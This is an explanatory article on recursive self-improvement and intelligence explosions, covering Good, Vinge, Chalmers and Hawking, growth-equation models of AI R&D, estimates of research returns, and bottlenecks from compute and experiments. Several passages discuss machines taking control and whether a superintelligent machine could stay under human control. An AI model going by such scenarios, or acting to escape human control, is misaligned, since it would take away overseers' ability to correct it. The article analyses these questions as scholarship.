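# Recursive self-improvement, human understanding, and whether human-AI teams can outperform AI working alone

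## The argument and its parts

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. If the process went far enough, it might produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would happen in months or less. According to an argument that goes back to the early years of computing, the resulting technology would be too advanced for people to understand, and humanity would become irrelevant. A common reply is that people working with AI would do better than AI working alone, so people would remain relevant.

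### From Turing to Hawking

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in a 1951 lecture. He suggested that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He imagined machines improving their thinking by talking to one another, and his argument did not depend on their designing better machines.

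The design loop came from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often omit when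 they quote the passage.

Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children was an easier and more usual way to make a human brain. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, but he offered no calculation to support this. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

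The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) further argued in *Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up all progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

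The physicist Stephen Hawking took the argument to the general public twice in 2014. On 1 May, in an article for The Independent, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They imagined such technology outsmarting financial markets and "developing weapons we cannot even understand". In a BBC interview that the news site Rappler dates to 2 December, Hawking predicted that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).

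### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as a set of premises, so that a critic has to choose which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

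1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Barring defeaters, AI+ will follow AI soon after.
3. Barring defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ soon after.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which makes his version much more cautious than Good's or Vinge's.

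Good's loop occurs in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers thinks its weakest point is what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on by halves. Each generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. An endless sequence of improvements is therefore not enough for an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the size of each gain relative to the one before, which the mathematical models of the loop are meant to determine.

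Chalmers argues that the argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create still better ones. It does not require intelligence to be a single thing. Other capacities, such as designing weapons or doing science, will grow explosively only to the extent that they increase with the self-amplifying one. He finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and treats each case as an empirical question.

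### What improves when AI improves AI

Good expected his machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he was right about that. Today's leading systems are language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The core of a language model is a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values, or weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Later stages of training reinforce outputs that score well on some task. Inference is the use of the finished model. Training takes a great deal of computing power before a model is ready, while inference takes some every time the model answers, and more when it works through a problem at length or when many copies run at once. A company that wants AI to do AI research has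 to divide its chips between training and inference.

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task or check one another, with no person involved in the work.

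Self-improvement can happen through ordinary model development, without a model rewriting itself as it runs. An agent writes training code or runs experiments on small models to find a better method. The company then trains a new model with new weights, and that model works on its own successor.

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the strict sense in *When AI builds itself*. It reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale, from researchers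 in China, that covers much the same range.

The loose sense fits the evidence better because it allows for degrees, but it needs a lower limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. An AI that writes more and more of a company's code does not meet that condition if the code doesn't make the next model better at research.

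*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a distinction that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew in 2015 between self-modification, weak self-improvement and strong self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites its own code is only modifying itself. In weak self-improvement, performance rises within a fixed method and the returns diminish. In strong self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving itself. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. Unlike the strict and loose senses, these categories depend on what improves and not on who does the work, so a laboratory full of people and AI agents could improve its own ability to improve without ever being autonomous.

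### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

The writer Eryk Salvaggio has asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. His *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with how recent models got better. Much of the gain in programming and mathematics came from training that checks each answer automatically and reinforces the text that led to correct ones. This works well for writing code but not for choosing a research question, and Salvaggio doubts that progress on checkable tasks brings the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Every improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgment, and the loop can be no better than that signal. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Agents from the same training supply little variety, and their output converges.

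His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave models the research questions from unpublished conference papers, let them design and run their own studies, and asked the human authors to grade the results. The models could set up the experiments, but they failed badly at choosing hypotheses, taking in feedback and recognising when an approach was hopeless.

A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, explains that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" means only that the process acts on itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a whole research system as the thing that improves, including the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy each new model. On that view, the term raises no puzzle about a machine's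 identity, and people can be part of what improves.

This resolves the problem with the word but not Salvaggio's real objection, because something inside the boundary still has to judge which changes are improvements. The microphone comparison overstates the problem, because an AI research loop gets information from outside the model whenever a program crashes or a newly trained network scores worse than the old one. The experiment is stronger evidence, though it measures the models of mid-2026 in a field where abilities change within months. In it, human judgment still mattered in deciding what to try and when to give up. If people supply that judgment, the "self" that improves is a team of people and AI, so whether such teams beat AI alone is a question about the loop as well as its consequences.

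Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. One reason may be that the usual story combines several predictions that each need their own evidence.

### Four claims that can come apart

The full argument contains four claims:

- The self-improvement loop accelerates.
- Its products become incomprehensible to people.
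- People therefore become irrelevant.
- Human-AI teams would not prevent this.

The loop could accelerate while people could still understand what it produced. Among the early examples of AI contributing to AI research, Ord lists a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run. A machine found the algorithm, but a person can check it by multiplying out the terms. Many such discoveries, arriving ever faster, would make AI cheaper and more capable without making it harder to understand. Good expected his theory to partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine. He gave up only on explaining the later ones, which machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was admitting ignorance, and the 2014 line about weapons begins with "One can imagine". Neither is an argument that people could not understand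 the results if somebody explained them.

People can also remain relevant without understanding how a technology works. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how the drugs produce unconsciousness, and heads of government decide whether to build weapons whose physics they could not follow. In both cases people know roughly what the thing does and can refuse it. Good's proviso that the machine be docile concerns this power to refuse. His machine surpasses everyone but still takes instruction, although he allowed for "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". Vinge thought the docile version incoherent, because such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. They disagree about control, and a full explanation of how the machine works would not settle the matter, since someone can understand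 a thing fully and still be unable to stop it.

People working unaided could also become irrelevant while people working with AI did not. Hawking's remark that humans could not compete assumes that they compete alone. In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost all human players, Vinge proposed tournaments for human-computer teams to find out whether a person could use the programs' power "to get something even better". If so, a player with a computer may be the best in the world, even though a player without one has no chance of winning.

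Good and Vinge both considered human-machine teams, and neither expected them to preserve the human position permanently. Good wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He then weakened the case for this division of labour by observing that much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and that a machine can take over routine work. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. But he thought it led to the same Singularity, and although he had hoped to find it clearly safer, he did not.

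### Augmentation and synergy

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working together to produce a single result. There are two standards for its success. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The reply to the argument depends on teams meeting this second, harder standard.

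Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-ray images and gets 70 right, while an AI gets 85 right. If the two together get 80 right, they do better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. This is augmentation without synergy, and a hospital that cared only about correct readings would do better using the AI alone. If the two together get 90 right, there is synergy, because each has caught some of the other's mistakes. If they get 65 right, there is neither augmentation nor synergy, because they do worse than the doctor alone.

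The two measures can move in opposite directions as AI improves. If the AI's score rises to 95, a doctor who simply copies its answers goes from 70 to 95, a larger augmentation than before, while contributing nothing. Synergy is now possible only on the five images the AI gets wrong, and the doctor has to know which five they are. In 1993, by contrast, Vinge judged that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The workstation could not have taken the test by itself, so almost any useful help from it produced synergy. The plentiful evidence that AI makes people more productive therefore mostly doesn't show whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone. Showing that requires comparing the team with the best AI can do without people, including a multi-agent system in which a second AI does the checking that the doctor used to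 do.

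## How the self-improvement loop speeds up or fades

In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, improvements continue forever without causing an explosion. Most recent work on whether AI research would behave like that uses an equation that economists developed for innovation in general. In this equation, better AI speeds up progress by supplying more research labour, but each discovery slows it down by leaving fewer easy ones to make.

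### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research and development (R&D) in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Researchers usually measure A as efficiency, so if a new method matches an old one's performance with half the computing power, A has doubled. E is effective research labour, which can come from people or AI.

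The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

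growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls whenever β is above 0. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. A laboratory that wants to keep improving its software by the same percentage every year must therefore keep hiring. If β and λ are both 1, it must double its staff each time its software doubles in quality.

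Full automation changes this, because the software then does the research. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research on them. If each AI researcher comes to need half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour E is then proportional to software quality A, and putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for acceleration is therefore that λ/β is above 1, and this ratio is the returns to research effort, r.

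When research labour grows at a steady rate, the ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of labour. Under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles the labour. If r is 1.5, that extra labour leads to one and a half further doublings of quality, more than the one that produced it. If r is 0.5, it leads to only half a doubling.

Below 1, progress fades but does not stop. For example, if λ is 0.5 less than β, software quality grows roughly with the square of time. It eventually passes every level, unlike the total in Chalmers's example, but each successive gain of the same percentage takes longer.

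### A worked example

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation, ignoring any limits from computing power or data. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before.

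For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training. The next doubling takes about 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and so on. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time in months is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

At that point, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks, and software quality is about 500 times what it was at the start. In the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow in less than two months. Chan and colleagues call this result impossible in reality, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

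A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers are more likely to duplicate work than to make everyone else more productive. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio r stays the same, β must fall to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the one before, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. With λ at 0.5, reaching that pace takes nearly four years.

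| λ | β | r = λ/β | λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 91% | 44 months |

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. An estimate of r alone is therefore not enough to predict when progress will reach any given point.

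Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt once labour is proportional to A. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' example both are about 1.39, but only because β is almost exactly 1. In the last row of the table, Ord's r would be 1.14.

The length of the first doubling is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress that include a threefold gain per year for the main stage of training and, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a tenfold gain per year for the whole process. At threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, and Chan and colleagues' 17 months become 29.

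### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. If software quality and research labour have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r this way for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field to approximate research labour, and earlier estimates of efficiency gains to measure software quality.

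Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress could still fade in both. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 on research input unrealistic and attribute them to a shortage of data, which makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. They hope the ratio is more reliable. The 17-month calculation needs the separate values, so the 23-month version is easier to defend.

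Several problems with the data could push the true value of r either way:

- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some methods, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when there is a lot of computing power to use them. Past estimates may therefore credit research with gains that a company with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat, which would make r too high.
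- Ideas move between fields. Language models use "residual connections", for example, which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language misses that work, but counting all papers on computer vision includes much that is irrelevant.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and better tools for the finished model. Including these would probably raise r.
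- Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant. The arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have been an acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They compared the growth of OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025, each weighted by its share of research costs, with a roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency. This gave an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold of 1. Allowing for the computing power that experiments need would cut all their estimates to about a third of their size, putting them below 1, but Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting results on how far research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

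Cunningham and colleagues likewise put the return to research at about 1, since both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They do not assume full automation, so their result also depends on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale. On their figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. A survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI implies about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. But they also think the figure has been rising, so it could still reach 15% soon.

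These estimates are so close to 1 that small errors would change the conclusion, and the equation may fail under the conditions that matter most. Economists have tested it on inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million of them, while leading companies now employ thousands. The equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts an enormous jump in speed on the day of the changeover to AI researchers. The 17-month example avoids this by starting from today's pace. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

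### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He gives examples from three industries. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because companies put far more labour and money into the research.

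This is good evidence that β is above 0, but every estimate of r already allows for that. Falling research productivity is compatible with an r well above 1, as the chip industry shows. In those 43 years chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore led to about five doublings of capacity, which gives an r of about 5. That effort included equipment as well as labour, so the figure is not directly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's. Even with an r this high, chips did not improve ever faster, because better chips did not supply most of the labour for designing the next ones.

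Thorstad's argument about how long growth can last is harder to answer. He notes that world population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that rapid growth will continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and that they cannot do so by pointing to current trends. Until someone does, he thinks the prediction deserves little credence.

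Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They say r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. *From AGI to ASI* likewise expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens at some unknown point. So the disagreement is partly about how much room for improvement remains. Chan and colleagues' example needs r to stay high while software quality rises about 500-fold. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Another gain of that size is therefore not outlandish, although the earlier one came while companies were buying vastly more chips.

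Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence also applies more strongly to some predictions than to others. He disputes the prediction of a machine like Chalmers's AI++, vastly more intelligent than any person. If AI research ran ten times as fast for a year or two, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but it might fall well short of producing such a machine.

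### Why generation time matters

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple model of an explosion, which Ord uses as an example. Suppose AI supplies all the labour needed to keep Moore's law going. When computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months:

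2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

In Solomonoff's model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. In terms of the growth equation, the model has λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never become harder to find, contrary to the history of the chip industry. Ord does not expect anything real to become infinite, but he studies such results, which mathematicians call singularities, because they show where a model must stop matching the world and what would have to happen on the way there.

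His main finding concerns generation time, which is how long one trip around the self-improvement loop takes. A company has to develop a method, train a model with it and put that model to work before the gain helps with the next round. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went straight back into research.

Improvement in discrete rounds can give very different results from continuous improvement. Suppose AI starts at level 2 and each round adds the square of its current level. After one round it reaches 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. If each round takes six months, AI is at a finite level of about 3.3 million after two years. A continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months, before the first round would have ended.

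Ord proves that a singularity in a stepwise process requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains must add up to an unlimited total.

A singularity requires AI's level, A, to grow without limit in a finite total time. If the generation time for round n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

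A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee that growth reaches infinity in finite time. In the example with squares, the level doubles more and more often, but the generation time stays at six months. The level eventually overtakes every exponential because its percentage growth rate keeps rising, yet it is finite at every date. Ord shows that this can happen even in a continuous model. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn from one another, AI grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Such cases are rare in continuous models, but Ord considers them the normal form of explosive growth when improvement comes in steps.

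This weakens the later part of Chan and colleagues' example. By the ninth doubling, software quality doubles about every 16 days, but they report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could improve a finished model without training a new one, or make training itself faster, but it is uncertain how much either would help. If the gains had to wait for a full training run, the equation would predict acceleration too early, because it counts improvements before anyone could use them.

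Ord thinks the time per round will probably reach a minimum. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the program that runs it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He suggests that progress will likely start at a steady human-driven rate, accelerate as automation shortens each round, and then continue at a much faster but steady rate until it levels off. The middle stages could still be dangerous, because even if AI research ran at a constant ten times its current speed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

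### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these models A measures efficiency, although Good's argument was about intelligence. Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He regards this as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. But many weak researchers may not achieve much. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world.

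Estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, which makes the problem worse. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but it does not directly increase the number of copies the company can run. To use these estimates, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". One brilliant researcher might contribute more than any number of mediocre ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

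Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates AI's efficiency from its capability. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. He divides AI research into many tasks and defines capability as the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, leaving less for each. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

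Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. He estimates the return on efficiency at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. It never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects poor measurement of that rate. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments.

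The choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. Each year, chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have multiplied. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that AI completed the kinds of task in the test without failing. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

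Acceleration might also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve ever faster at optimising its own training but at an ordinary pace in work where nobody can check the answer quickly. Acceleration might also be temporary. If AI speeds up one part of training and not another, the slower part soon takes up most of the time, and speeding up the first part further makes little difference. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

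## Computing power, experiments and human work as limits on speed

The simplest form of the growth equation has only two inputs, research labour and the software itself. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, time for training runs and, so far, people who choose what to try and judge the results. If any of these stays scarce, extra AI researchers add less than the equation predicts.

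### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Suppose a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments than before. The researchers could design each experiment more carefully and discard bad ideas before using computing power to test them. But if every promising idea still needs a large test, most of the researchers will be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far labour can replace computing power. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company trying to keep its costs down raises its ratio of computing power to staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the company can produce. If σ is 0, the company needs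 them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

Whitfill and Wu combine research computing power, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. Suppose γ is 0.5, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold, and more labour would raise it further without limit. If σ is 0.5, effort not quite doubles, and no amount of labour could ever more than double it.

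When F replaces labour in the growth equation, the condition for acceleration stays the same if σ is above 1: the returns to research effort, r, must be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

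The estimate of σ uses data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. There are 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They appear to have substituted computing power for labour, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58.

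Their alternative version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the leading ones, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with human work. The estimate of σ in this version drops to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

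The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to decide between them. For the split between research and training, Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied its ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold. And if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

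How much computing power limits progress depends heavily on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. A single gain of this kind would raise the limit, but to remove it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small scales already works and that further research could improve it, but they consider the evidence mixed.

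Chips have to run the AI researchers themselves as well as their experiments, so Cunningham and colleagues list inference as a separate bottleneck, along with data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models can generate their own training data, because a program can check the answers.

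For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing power thought engineers could overcome the shortage, while others saw physical limits that might prevent explosive growth.

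### Training runs and real-world tests

More computing power would not remove every delay. If a training run takes three months or more, any improvement that needs a new model takes at least that long. Better methods can shorten the run. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in about six weeks instead of three months, but to get a more capable one, it has to use some of the saved time for more training.

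Companies can avoid some full training runs by repeatedly training an existing model further. They can also try ideas on small models first, although they cannot confirm this way that a method works at full size. Using more chips at once could also shorten a run, but a larger stock of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Tests in the physical world are harder to speed up. A medical trial with a five-year follow-up takes five years, however quickly an AI designed the drug. AI could choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or help run more trials at the same time. It could also replace some tests with simulations, but only where earlier tests have shown the simulation to be accurate. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute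 it and give it to each patient.

AI research depends less on such tests than medicine does, because most of its experiments are computer programs. AI could therefore improve very quickly while the technologies it helps design arrive much more slowly. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI far better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, given the time needed for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval.

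### Chollet and Chiang on surroundings and many minds

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more generally that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grew up without human contact would not learn to speak, however good the child's brain was. Most of what a scientist can do comes from language, books, instruments and colleagues, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by those surroundings. Chollet also observed that science already improves its own tools, yet has progressed at a roughly steady rate despite enormous growth in the number of scientists.

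The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in The New Yorker in 2021. One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that produces fast programs can become faster by translating its own code. But it still produces the same programs as before, and translating itself again doesn't make it any faster. Chiang thought that civilisation as a whole does improve itself, because many people build on one another's inventions. He saw no reason to expect one machine as intelligent as a person to do this alone, since no person has done so.

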